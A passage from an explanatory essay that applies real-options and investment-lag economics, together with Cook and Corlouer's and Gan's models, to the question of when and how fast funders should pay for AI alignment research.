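| 2 | 15% | 84% | 1.47 | 51% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 1.52 | 44% | 2.54 |

The multiples are upper limits because the calculation ignores further increases in the risk that the unused option will lapse, which would make waiting less attractive and lower the multiples a little. For three-year work started today, the true multiple must be between 1.46, the break-even point, and 1.64.

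A three-year direction worth 1.8 times its cost should therefore start immediately. After two years of waiting, it would need to be worth 1.96 times its cost to break even on average, so the funder should drop it if it hasn't started by then. If the hazard is instead constant at about 16 percent a year, which gives the same median arrival date, the required multiple is 2.2 and the funder should not start the direction. The median date alone therefore doesn't settle the choice. A funder who considers the next few years fairly safe and later years much more dangerous has a good reason to start its slow directions first.

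The hazard can also fall. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two theories of AI progress, which imply constant hazards of 40 percent and 4 percent a year. If three years pass without transformative AI, the funder should reduce its confidence in the first theory to about 25 percent. Its overall hazard then drops from 22 to 13 percent, and the chance that three-year work finishes in time rises from 59 to 74 percent. Each year without transformative AI therefore makes slow research more attractive, but a funder who waits three years for this improvement faces a 41 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime.

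### What economists have found about slow projects

Economists have studied construction lead times, which they call investment lags or time to build. In their models, the firm can usually keep its option forever, and the uncertainty is about what the finished project will be worth.

Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, consider a factory that costs $6 million and earns nothing until it is complete. The firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. It can stop at any time and resume later at no extra cost. The firm needs a separate investment threshold for each stage of construction.

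With $5 million still to spend, the firm should continue only if a completed factory would be worth at least $9.49 million. A firm that could not pause construction would break even at about $6.4 million. These figures assume 2 percent interest, 20 percent volatility and a 6 percent yearly cost of not having the completed factory. Majd and Pindyck conclude that uncertainty discourages investment more when projects take time to build.

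They also find that the cost of delay has two opposing effects. A higher cost makes waiting less attractive, as it would if the firm could build the factory overnight. But the firm also earns nothing from the factory during construction, so a higher cost makes a slow project worth less at the start. At 6 percent a year, six years of construction reduce the value of a $10 million factory to about $7 million for a firm that begins today. A high arrival hazard affects slow research in the same way, although the loss comes from the risk of finishing too late.

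In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that lags can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty. Stein and Stone explain why in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D* (2013). Without a lag, a firm that waits gives up profits now, and it knows roughly how large they are. With a long lag, it gives up profits in the distant future, and greater uncertainty can make those profits larger on average.

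Suppose a year's delay costs a firm one year of profit, and the firm can close its plant in a bad year. Without a lag, the firm loses this year's profit, which it knows to be 100. With a five-year lag, it loses the profit of the fifth year. If that profit could be 150 or 50 with equal probability, the average loss is still 100. If it could be 250 or −50, the firm would close the plant in the bad case and earn nothing, so the average loss rises to 125. More uncertainty makes waiting more expensive here, although it also makes waiting more informative. Bar-Ilan and Strange found numerically that the first effect can be stronger.

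*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) estimates the size of the effect for an electricity company deciding when to build new plants. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year, and the company pays a penalty when it cannot meet demand. With a one-year lag, raising the standard deviation of yearly demand growth from 10 to 450 megawatts delays the next plant by about a year. With an eight-year lag, the same increase makes the company build slightly earlier.

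The reason is that a company that can build instantly doesn't have to worry about a shortage, only about unused plants, so it waits. When building takes eight years, a surge in demand would leave the company short for a long time, so it has to start early to guard against that. The two concerns roughly cancel out. If the company doesn't discount the future, any lag longer than about ten months makes its plans independent of uncertainty. A more serious shortage gives it more reason to start early. When Bar-Ilan and colleagues doubled the penalty for a shortage in the eight-year case, the company began its next plant about ten months sooner.

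Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, changed Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it exactly. He found that uncertainty always discourages investment if the lag is short enough, but that with a long enough lag it encourages investment over some range of uncertainty and discourages it outside that range. The range widens as the lag grows, or as profits become more convex, meaning that good conditions add more to profit than equally bad conditions take away. According to the summary of an earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, the profit level that triggers investment rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. Since a higher trigger means less investment, that would put the encouraging range at high uncertainty instead of low. The safer conclusion is that a long lag makes it possible,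 but not certain, that uncertainty will encourage investment.

Some evidence suggests that research responds to uncertainty differently from construction. Stein and Stone studied 3,965 listed US companies from 2001 to 2011 and measured uncertainty by the share-price volatility implied by each company's option prices. To separate cause from effect, they used differences in how much energy and currency prices matter to each industry. Greater uncertainty reduced hiring and spending on buildings, equipment and advertising, but increased spending on research and development.

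Stein and Stone think two likely explanations are long lags and the fact that firms often have to do research to find out whether it will work. The data do not show how much each contributes. Some earlier studies they review found the opposite. German manufacturers, for example, did less research when sales of their recent products had been volatile, although Stein and Stone suspect that this partly reflects lower expected returns. Companies' behaviour also doesn't establish what an alignment funder should do.

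### Which assumptions fit alignment research

All these models assume a long wait between payment and benefit, which fits alignment research well. Majd and Pindyck's limit on the rate of spending also fits, because doubling a grant rarely halves the time a project takes. Some experiments depend on the results of others, and new researchers need training.

The assumption that work can be paused for free fits alignment research less well. Majd and Pindyck acknowledge that a real firm would have to pay to maintain a half-built factory and keep its workforce available. A research team without funding may take other jobs, and a funder that wanted to resume would have to recruit again. However, the funder can stop paying for disappointing work, and this kind of freedom makes uncertainty less harmful in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model.

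The penalty for a shortage also has a rough counterpart, because the harm could be severe if developers build very powerful systems before an adequate alignment method is ready. But an electricity company that builds too late suffers a shortage for a few years and then has the plant it needs, while an alignment funder may get no benefit from a late result. The case for an early start could therefore be stronger than in the electricity model, provided that the work has a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

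A more serious mismatch is that in Majd and Pindyck's model, news about the factory's value arrives at the same rate whether or not the firm builds. The hurdle formula makes the same assumption about *V*, so it overstates the value of waiting when a funder can learn only by paying for the work. For instance, the pharmaceutical company in Crouzet and Eberly's example has to run trials to learn whether a drug will pass them.

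The formula also assumes that the arrival of transformative AI is independent of changes in *V*. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) notes that models of technology investment commonly treat breakthroughs as independent events with a constant hazard rate. It instead studies a case where developers produce a better technology only once market conditions are good enough to cover their costs. A firm deciding when to invest doesn't know how good conditions must be, so it learns about the likely timing by watching the market.

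The value and timing of alignment research may be similarly connected. More capable AI models could make some research more valuable by giving researchers better systems to study, but the same progress could bring transformative AI closer. If a funder waits for *V* to rise, the hazard might rise with it, leaving the better research direction less time to finish. In that case, even a funder who used the hurdle that includes the hazard would wait too long.

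In Décamps and colleagues' model, however, a breakthrough gives the firm a better project, so the prospect of one makes the firm demand a higher return before it invests in the existing technology. The prospect of transformative AI has the opposite effect here only because the funder's option is assumed to end when it arrives. Less powerful AI could improve alignment research before then, and a funder who expected this would have another reason to wait.

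## What waiting can teach and what only the work can teach

The hurdle multiples above assume that a funder's estimate of a research direction improves equally fast whether or not anyone works on it. That is roughly true of some questions. A funder who waits can learn from new AI models what kind of systems developers are building. But researchers usually find out whether a method works by trying it.

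| Question | How a funder can learn the answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of systems will developers build? | Wait for new models |
| Which safety methods will developers adopt? | Wait and watch what they do |
| Does a method work on current models? | Pay for experiments, unless somebody else does |
| Does it still work on much more capable models? | Wait for the models, then pay for experiments |

### Two kinds of uncertainty

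Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in projects whose cost is hard to predict, such as nuclear power plants and new drugs. *Technical uncertainty* is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and the firm can resolve it only by carrying out the project. *Input cost uncertainty* comes from wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm is building.

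He gives a small example of each:

- **Technical uncertainty.** A project worth $2.80 costs $1 to begin. There is an even chance that this completes it, and otherwise a second phase costs another $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the firm can spend the $1 and give up if it turns out to need the second phase. Its expected gain is then 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40, so it should begin. Waiting gains nothing, because the firm can't find out about the second phase without doing the first.
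- **Input cost uncertainty.** A project worth $3.20 costs $3 today. Next year it will cost $2 or $4, with equal probability. Building now gains $0.20. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60. The firm should wait, although the project is already profitable.

Pindyck also calculated the highest expected cost at which a firm should begin a project worth 10, if it can spend at most 2 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. Some of his results are below. The first column gives the standard deviation of the project's total cost, as a share of its expected cost, when input costs are steady.

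| Technical uncertainty | Steady input costs | Input costs fluctuate by 20% a year | Input costs fluctuate by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 47% | 10.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Without uncertainty, the limit is 8.9 instead of 10, because the firm pays during construction and gets the value only at the end. High technical uncertainty raises the limit to 13.8, so the firm should begin some projects even if it expects them to cost more than they are worth. Fluctuating input costs lower the limit, and their effect is stronger. Pindyck concluded that more uncertainty probably discourages most large industrial projects and encourages only investments such as research programmes, where technical uncertainty matters far more.

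His main application was the American nuclear industry at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an expected cost of $1,435. If the only uncertainty had been technical, utilities should have built when the expected cost was below a limit of between $1,609 and $1,881, so the average plant was worth building. But regulations were also changing unpredictably. A yearly fluctuation of 7 percent in expected costs lowered the limit to between $1,251 and $1,293, so utilities should usually have waited to see what regulators did. At 20 percent, they should have stopped work even on plants that were 40 percent complete, assuming they could stop for free and resume later.

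Alignment research involves both kinds of uncertainty. A funder who doubts whether a method works has a reason to start, as with the difficulty of finishing a power plant, while one who is unsure what systems developers will build has a reason to wait, as with the regulations on the plant. A funder therefore can't tell from the amount of uncertainty alone whether to hurry.

### Beginning a project that looks like a loss

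In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) derived a rule for when to continue a project whose value becomes clear only as the work proceeds. The funder pays as it goes, receives the benefit only if it completes the project, and can stop at any point.

Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the expected benefit, and *σ* the standard deviation of the benefit. The funder should continue if

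*C* < *σ* × *n*(*μ*/*σ*) / [1 − *N*(*μ*/*σ*)]

*N* is the same normal probability as in the option formula, and *n* is the height of the bell curve at the number in brackets. The rule assumes that the benefit is normally distributed, that its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the funder reviews the project continuously. For a project with an expected cost of 10, the rule gives these thresholds.

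| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | About 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

In the last row, the funder should start the project even though it expects the finished project to do harm. The early stages might reveal a very large benefit, and the funder would stop before completion if they confirmed the harm.

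Only uncertainty that the work can remove counts towards *σ*. Roberts and Weitzman show that any remaining doubt about the benefit has no effect on the decision. For example, doubt about whether developers will ever use a method doesn't help justify a first stage if experiments can't settle it. They also conclude that a funder who can choose the order of the work should begin with the stages that give the most information for their cost. So a cheap test that could rule out a method should come before the expensive engineering needed to use it.

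In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to a proposed American programme for making liquid fuel from coal. They assumed that $10 billion in subsidies would reduce the standard deviation of the fuel's eventual cost by $10 a barrel. On that assumption, the government should continue as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. They thought the government should have been asking whether the fuel looked good enough to justify "taking a further look", not whether to build an entire industry.

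A funder probably doesn't need to review a project continuously, since Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four opportunities to stop would be practically as good as an unlimited number. A more serious limitation for alignment is that their model leaves out the best timing and speed of development, so it shows why a first stage can be worth paying for but not whether a funder with a deadline has time for one.

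### Starting, staging and waiting compared

The earlier example had a direction that cost 10, with a 0.4 chance of a success worth 30. Suppose now that the funder can split the work. A pilot costing 2 reveals whether the direction will succeed, and another 8 completes it. As before, a year's wait would also reveal the answer. If *q* is the chance of finishing in time under each plan, the plans are worth:

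- **Starting:** 0.4 × 30*q* − 10 = 12*q* − 10
- **Staging:** 0.4 × (30*q* − 8) − 2 = 12*q* − 5.2
- **Waiting:** 0.4 × (30*q* − 10) = 12*q* − 4

If waiting, staging and starting in full all had the same chance *q* of finishing in time, waiting would be best. It would beat staging by 1.2, because it avoids spending 2 on a pilot in the 60 percent of cases where the direction fails. Each 0.1 of *q* is also worth 1.2, so staging is better if waiting lowers *q* by more than 0.1. Staging would beat a full start by 4.8, so a full start is better only if reviewing the pilot lowers *q* by more than 0.4.

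If the arrival hazard is constant at 20 percent a year and the research takes two years, work begun now has a 67 percent chance of finishing in time. Work begun a year from now has a 55 percent chance, as seen today. The table adds two other hazard rates, and assumes that the funder reviews the pilot without delaying the work.

| Arrival hazard | Starting | Staging | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
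| 10% | −0.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | −3.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A full start loses money at all three hazards. Staging overtakes waiting at a hazard of about 14 percent.

These figures count the grant as spent even if transformative AI arrives during the year of waiting. A funder that recognised the arrival would keep its money, which raises the value of waiting to 3.3 at a 20 percent hazard. Staging allows the same saving if transformative AI arrives during the pilot, which makes staging with a six-month pilot worth 3.1. The funder may not get these savings because, as Muehlhauser warned, events could settle the outcome before anyone notices. Either way, the two plans are nearly equal at this hazard, so the funder can choose between them on practical grounds.

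One such detail is the time between the pilot and the second grant. At a 20 percent hazard, a gap of more than about two months makes staging worse than waiting, even if the funder spends its money regardless of when transformative AI arrives. The Alignment Project applicant described a timetable with almost four months between the fund's launch and its decisions. A gap that long would reduce the value of staging to about 2.4. A funder can avoid the loss by agreeing in advance what result would release the rest of the money, or by paying the team while it decides.

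If success is worth 100 instead of 30, staging is better than waiting once waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time by 0.03, and a full start is better than staging once the review lowers that chance by 0.12. At the same hazard, a review would have to last about a year to lower it that much. A large payoff therefore rules out a long wait sooner than it rules out a pilot.

### When the information does not come

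So far, the pilot and the year of waiting have been equally informative. The next table shows what happens at a 20 percent hazard if the funder learns nothing from one of them.

| | Starting | Staging | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal the answer | −2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| The pilot teaches nothing | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | −2.0 | 2.8 | −3.4 |

If funders learn nothing from a pilot, it is just the first fifth of a full start. If they learn nothing by waiting, a full start today makes a loss, a late start makes a bigger one, and only the pilot makes a profit.

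Waiting might also have only a one-half chance of bringing the answer. Suppose the funder waits, then runs the pilot a year late if no answer has come. This plan is worth 2.0, compared with 2.8 for running the pilot today. Waiting is therefore a poor choice when nobody else is likely to run the experiment, even if the funder can still run the pilot later.

Real pilots are also less reliable than this one. If the pilot is right 90 percent of the time, whether the direction is good or bad, staging is worth 1.9. At 80 percent it is worth 0.9, and below about 71 percent it loses money. A small experiment on a weak model may well fall below that threshold if the method would behave differently on a more capable model. Before paying for a pilot, a funder should ask which results would lead it to stop funding the direction, and how much it would trust those results.

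### Why the best date depends on the type of work

Ord's 2014 case for waiting was based on nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what a problem will require. In the same essay, he described four effects that favour acting early.

*Course setting* means working out whether people are heading in the right direction. If alignment funders are supporting the wrong kind of research, correcting this now saves more wasted effort than correcting it in five years. A pilot whose result would redirect later grants also saves more if it is run early.

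*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as a university degree or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains earlier have longer to use them.

*Growth* increases the labour available later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting others to a cause could eventually produce a hundred hours of work, although fast growth might also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

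*Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders can't construct the tenth floor before the ninth, and research with a long chain of such steps needs an early start. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

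He concluded that the following decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that research on specific risks should increase in the decades after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or which parts of it to study, or that would attract academics and donors.

Short AI timelines weaken several of these reasons for delaying research. Nearsightedness matters less when the systems are only a few years away, and growth has less time to produce results. Suppose a researcher spends a year training others, which adds the equivalent of a quarter of a full-time researcher from then on. It takes four years for the added research to make up for the year spent training. With three years left, the researcher would contribute more by doing research, but with thirty years left, the training would add more than seven years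 of research. Ord's recommended decade of preparation has also passed, so even on his original schedule the emphasis should now be moving towards specific research.

### Serial and parallel research

Some alignment researchers give serial depth much more weight than Ord did. They distinguish *parallel research*, which many people can do at the same time, from *serial research*, in which each step depends on the one before. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel, since a hundred teams can test a hundred behaviours at once. Developing a theory of how minds pursue goals may be mostly serial, because researchers need the right concepts before they can ask the next question.

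A funder can make up for a late start on parallel research by hiring more people. Suppose a project needs 60 researcher-years of separate experiments. Ideally, 20 people could finish it in three years, or 60 people in one. Another project has three steps that must be done in order, and each takes two years however many people work on it. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in eight years, the parallel project could start as late as seven years from now with 60 people, but the serial project would have to start within two years.

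This argument does not always favour serial research, because short timelines can leave too little time for the research that most needed an early start. At a constant hazard of 20 percent a year, the six-year project has only a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, so to break even it would have to be worth 3.3 times its cost when finished.

Gaps between grants also harm serial research more than parallel research. A four-month gap after each of the first two steps would reduce the serial project's chance of finishing from 30 to 26 percent. In the parallel project, the funder could review the first experiments while others continued.

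It can be hard to tell in advance which research is serial. If researchers don't yet know what concepts a theory needs, experiments on current models might help them find out, and the serial steps would then depend on parallel work. A theory that seems to need three successive insights might turn out to need only one. A funder should treat serial depth as another uncertain quantity, which a small first stage could help estimate.

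### The objection that early work may aim at the wrong systems

The economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019. He expected AI to deserve a good deal of effort eventually, but he thought it was too early to work much on its risks when nobody knew how the systems would work, how they would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy them. In his view, people who usefully anticipate problems are generally working with concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions.

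Hanson compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could not have known what most of those problems were, and setting up a research field wouldn't have helped, since its members would have spent centuries studying something else. He also pointed out that money saved now can pay for more work later.

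If Hanson is right, a pilot can mislead a funder, because a method might pass every test on today's models and still be useless for the systems that matter. Let *t* be the chance that the findings apply to those systems. In the staging example at a 20 percent hazard, the prize is then worth only 30*t* on average, and staging is worth 8.0*t* − 5.2. The plan breaks even only if the funder is at least 65 percent confident that the findings will apply.

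But the funder also learns about the world during the pilot. If by the end of a one-year pilot it knows both whether the method works and whether developers are building suitable systems, it pays the remaining 8 only if both answers are favourable. The plan is then worth 4.8*t* − 2, and the necessary confidence falls to about 41 percent. A pilot can therefore be worthwhile even for a funder who takes Hanson's objection seriously.

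Such a funder might still prefer to postpone the pilot. *Valuing Options to Learn* (Murto, 2004) analyses an investment where the firm can watch one source of uncertainty for free but has to pay to resolve another. The firm must therefore choose when to learn as well as when to invest. In the example here, if *t* is below about 0.6, the funder does better to wait a year, see what developers build, and run the pilot only if the result is favourable. If the funder could keep its money whenever transformative AI arrived first, the threshold would be about 0.75. A funder who expects transformative AI to resemble current models might well put *t* above both thresholds, but one who expects a fundamentally new design probably would not.

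Hanson accepted that early work would make sense if AI arrived suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence. He said that if the average wait were two centuries but arrival were equally likely every year, the half-percent chance of arrival in the next year would be high enough to justify doing something. The earlier models assume the same constant hazard. But he thought progress was more likely to be gradual, which would make the date more predictable and allow people to wait until problems appeared.

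Even then, they couldn't wait until the last moment. Hanson's condition was that building a field should take roughly as long as the time left until people need it. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so the condition was far from met. For a funder who expects transformative AI within a decade, a field that takes several years to build may already meet it. The return on unspent money also matters much less over such a period. In three years, savings grow by only 16 percent at 5 percent a year, while a 20 percent hazard reduces the chance of finishing in time by 45 percent.

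AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related view, that safety work is probably better when done just before developers build the dangerous system. Researchers would then have a concrete design to study, which would answer much of Hanson's objection. On this view, developers might do best to continue to the verge of dangerous AI, then pause while researchers do the safety work. The pause would postpone the expiry of the funder's option, so the plan depends on developers being willing to pause for as long as the research takes. If they might not, the funder's estimate of the arrival hazard has to include the risk that they continue. Research with many serial steps would suffer most if the pause ended too soon.

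## Numerical models of when to pay for AI safety research

The hurdle multiple tests one research direction at a time. A funder with an endowment has a broader choice: how much to spend on research each year and how much to save for later research. Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated the best yearly spending for such a funder over several decades in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

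Other models cover only the last stage of AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) looks for the best time to pause for safety research during 18 months in which AI systems increasingly automate AI research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should delay launching AI that far surpasses human abilities.

| | Cook and Corlouer | Gan | Bostrom |
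|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Highest chance that advanced AI goes well | Lowest chance of a catastrophe | Longest expected life for people alive today |
| Choice | Yearly spending | Date of a pause for safety research | Length of the delay before launch |
| Gain from waiting | Investment returns | More productive research, fresher knowledge | A safer launch |
| Cost of waiting | AI may arrive first, and fewer years remain for research | Earlier dangers go unprotected | People die of other causes in the meantime |

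### A budget spread over decades

Cook and Corlouer imagined a single funder controlling all the money that effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, had set aside for risks from AI. The funder can pay for research or for influence over AI developers, or invest the money to spend later. Its goal is to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for the event that ends the planning period, goes well.

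Their model works in five steps:

1. Savings earn a return, initially 20 percent a year and eventually 8.5 percent.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research, and doubling influence spending produces 15 percent more influence.
3. Both stocks lose value. Research loses about 3 percent a year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.
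4. The two stocks combine into a single number, *S*, for how prepared the funder is. If AGI arrives, the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))). This curve is S-shaped: extra preparedness adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. The constant *l* sets its steepness, and *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance.
5. The model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year, with a discount of 2 percent a year for other disasters. The best plan has the highest total.

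Diminishing returns explain much of the case for starting early. In the model, spending *x* in a year produces research in proportion to *x*^0.3. Suppose eight years remain, savings earn nothing and research never goes out of date. Spreading the budget evenly over all eight years produces 4.3 times as much research as spending it in one year. Waiting four years and spreading it evenly over the last four produces 2.6 times as much. Even if the money doubled during the wait, it would produce only 3.2 times as much, because it would still be spent over four years instead of eight.

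The S-shaped curve can have the opposite effect. Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty. The last two columns of the table below follow from their inputs.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | First gain per unit of preparedness | Extra units needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 3.8 points | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.2 points | 64 |

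In the hard case, early spending achieves little unless the funder can eventually afford enough preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve. This may be a reason to let the money grow before spending it.

### How much to spend each year

The table gives the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The last column compares the whole plan with spending 4 percent of capital every year, split equally between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the movement was spending at most 3 percent.

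| Median arrival of AGI | Difficulty | Best yearly spending | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Easy | 25% | 37.6% |
| 2030 | Medium | 30% | 39.3% |
| 2030 | Hard | 35% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | Easy | 18% | 18.4% |
| 2040 | Medium | 12% | 14.9% |
| 2040 | Hard | 6% or 8% | 5.9% |
| 2050 | Easy | 15% | 11.8% |
| 2050 | Medium | 10% | 12.0% |
| 2050 | Hard | 5% to 9% | 1.6% |

Two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different spending rates in different parts of their text. The text also puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30 percent, twice the 14.9 percent in their results table. The gains are relative, so a 14.9 percent improvement would raise a 30 percent chance of success to about 34 percent.

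Shorter timelines raise spending at every level of difficulty, most sharply in the hard case. With a 2030 median, a funder facing a hard problem has little time to save and spends about a third of its capital each year. With later medians, it does better by saving more and building up to the steep part of the curve. The choice of spending rate may matter less than these differences suggest, since in the hard case with a 2050 median the best plan is only 1.6 percent better than spending 4 percent a year (last column).

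Cook and Corlouer argue for faster spending than the earlier work they cite. Some of that work, including Michael Dickens's from 2020, recommended investing now to spend more later because discount rates were low, and some estimated the best spending rate at just over 1 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer's figures are higher largely because they account for AI timelines, and money invested for later achieves nothing if AGI arrives first.

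The model's inputs were rough guesses. It has around 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. The funder starts with $4 billion. This figure was based on estimates of the movement's wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. If the funder starts with a tenth as much, the discounted chance of success falls from 0.32 to 0.09, and the funder saves more at first.

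In November 2022, Cook tried a version with nearly all the inputs uncertain. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are well below most of those in the table, though Cook warned that he had run few simulations. They still exceed what the movement was spending, so the conclusion that it should spend more is better supported than a figure like 30 percent.

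The percentages are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2030 case, a funder had about eight years until the median date, but a funder with the same median today has about half as long. The available money, research and influence have also changed.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treats other people's research, especially for long timelines. In the model, the funder's stock of research grows only through its own spending, so the funder can't wait for a university to solve the problem at no cost. Leaving this possibility out makes waiting look worse than it is. The model also assumes that AI progress doesn't make safety research cheaper, though a user can approximate that effect by changing the inputs.

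### When saving wins

In a few cases, the best plan is to save even though AGI will probably arrive soon. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, but the funder starts with a 0.1 percent chance of success and would still have almost no chance that year. Spending everything before 2030 would achieve little, while a few decades of investment growth would let the funder reach the steep part of the success curve. The funder therefore saves for the less likely worlds in which AGI arrives late.

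For a funder who expects short timelines, saving for long ones requires a low risk of other disasters, since the funder has to survive long enough to use its savings. Influence must also either stay affordable or matter little. Cook and Corlouer found that these conditions seldom hold at the same time, so they advised most such funders against saving for long timelines.

Even a funder whose median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI is 2050 should spend heavily now if research can't substitute for influence and influence is about to become much more expensive. It would be planning for an early arrival that it considers unlikely, because it can buy influence cheaply only by spending early.

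In Cook and Corlouer's model, research is serial if it becomes more expensive as the field advances and a few difficult problems hold everyone up. Making research highly serial raised the best early spending rate, as did making it highly parallel, so that each advance opened up more separate problems. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result more surprising and left the explanation to later work.

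The model offers only limited support for starting serial research early. Its equations represent the need to do steps in order as rising costs, so a funder with enough money can still buy progress quickly. That would be impossible if each step took a fixed time.

### What a late warning is worth

A funder might keep money in reserve in case it becomes clear that AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer modelled such a warning, which they called a fire alarm. If the funder could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months, the discounted chance of success was 36 percent higher than without a warning. If the warning came a year ahead and the funder could spend a fifth of its money, the discounted chance was 56 percent higher.

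Despite these gains, the possibility of a warning raised the best spending rate beforehand, probably because the model assumes that money buys little during the emergency. Spending ten times as much then would produce research only 12 percent faster, while doubling the research done beforehand would speed it up by 23 percent. A funder therefore prepares for the warning mainly by paying for research rather than saving money.

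Whether this would hold in practice depends on who could still do useful work. Cook and Corlouer expected that perhaps only a few skilled researchers, possibly inside the leading AI company, would have the necessary information and tools. If outside teams could use AI systems to do research quickly, money spent late would achieve more than it does in the model, and keeping a reserve would make more sense.

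An extension of the model from December 2022 estimates the value of knowing the timeline earlier. It compares a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. Assuming medium difficulty, each follows the best spending plan for its forecast.

| Funder's forecast | Correct forecast | Chance of success with the wrong plan | Chance of success with the right plan | Gain from learning the truth |
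|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 2027 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| 2027 | 2039 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

The more expensive mistake is to be confident of short timelines when AGI is further away. A funder who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends money that it could have invested for another decade, while one who wrongly expects it in 2039 spends too little in the early years but still has the rest of its money. This is the usual argument for keeping an option open, and here it is a reason not to rush spending.

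If a funder changes its confidence in either timeline by less than ten percentage points, though, its best plan barely changes and it gains almost nothing. Delaying grants to refine a forecast is therefore worthwhile only if the funder might find evidence that would change its mind considerably, and Ord doubts that such evidence will arrive in time.

### The value of a month's pause

Gan's model starts roughly where Cook and Corlouer's ends. It covers an 18-month takeoff, from when an AI can fully automate software engineering to when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. During this time, a company divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The company also accumulates safety knowledge, which makes every later AI less dangerous.

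Until now, "hazard" has meant the rate at which transformative AI arrives. Gan uses the word for the monthly rate of catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This hazard has two parts:

- **State hazard** comes from having a model of a given capability in operation. It continues during a pause.
- **Step hazard** comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It stops during a pause.

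Let *S* now stand for the stock of safety knowledge. The total hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*)

At the company's usual rate of safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, and each month's growth removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan assumes this probability is 75 percent if nobody slows down, so *H* is 1.386 in that case.

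Suppose the company stops development for a month, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly as before. The month adds an amount of knowledge *m*, which protects against the cumulative hazard still ahead, *A*. But the company also spends an extra month exposed to the state hazard of its current model, *w*. For a short pause, the reduction in cumulative hazard per month is

*mA* − *w*

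Gan's formulas give the following values at different points in the takeoff.

| Month | Hazard still ahead, *A* | Benefit of learning, *mA* | Danger of waiting, *w* | Value of a month's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

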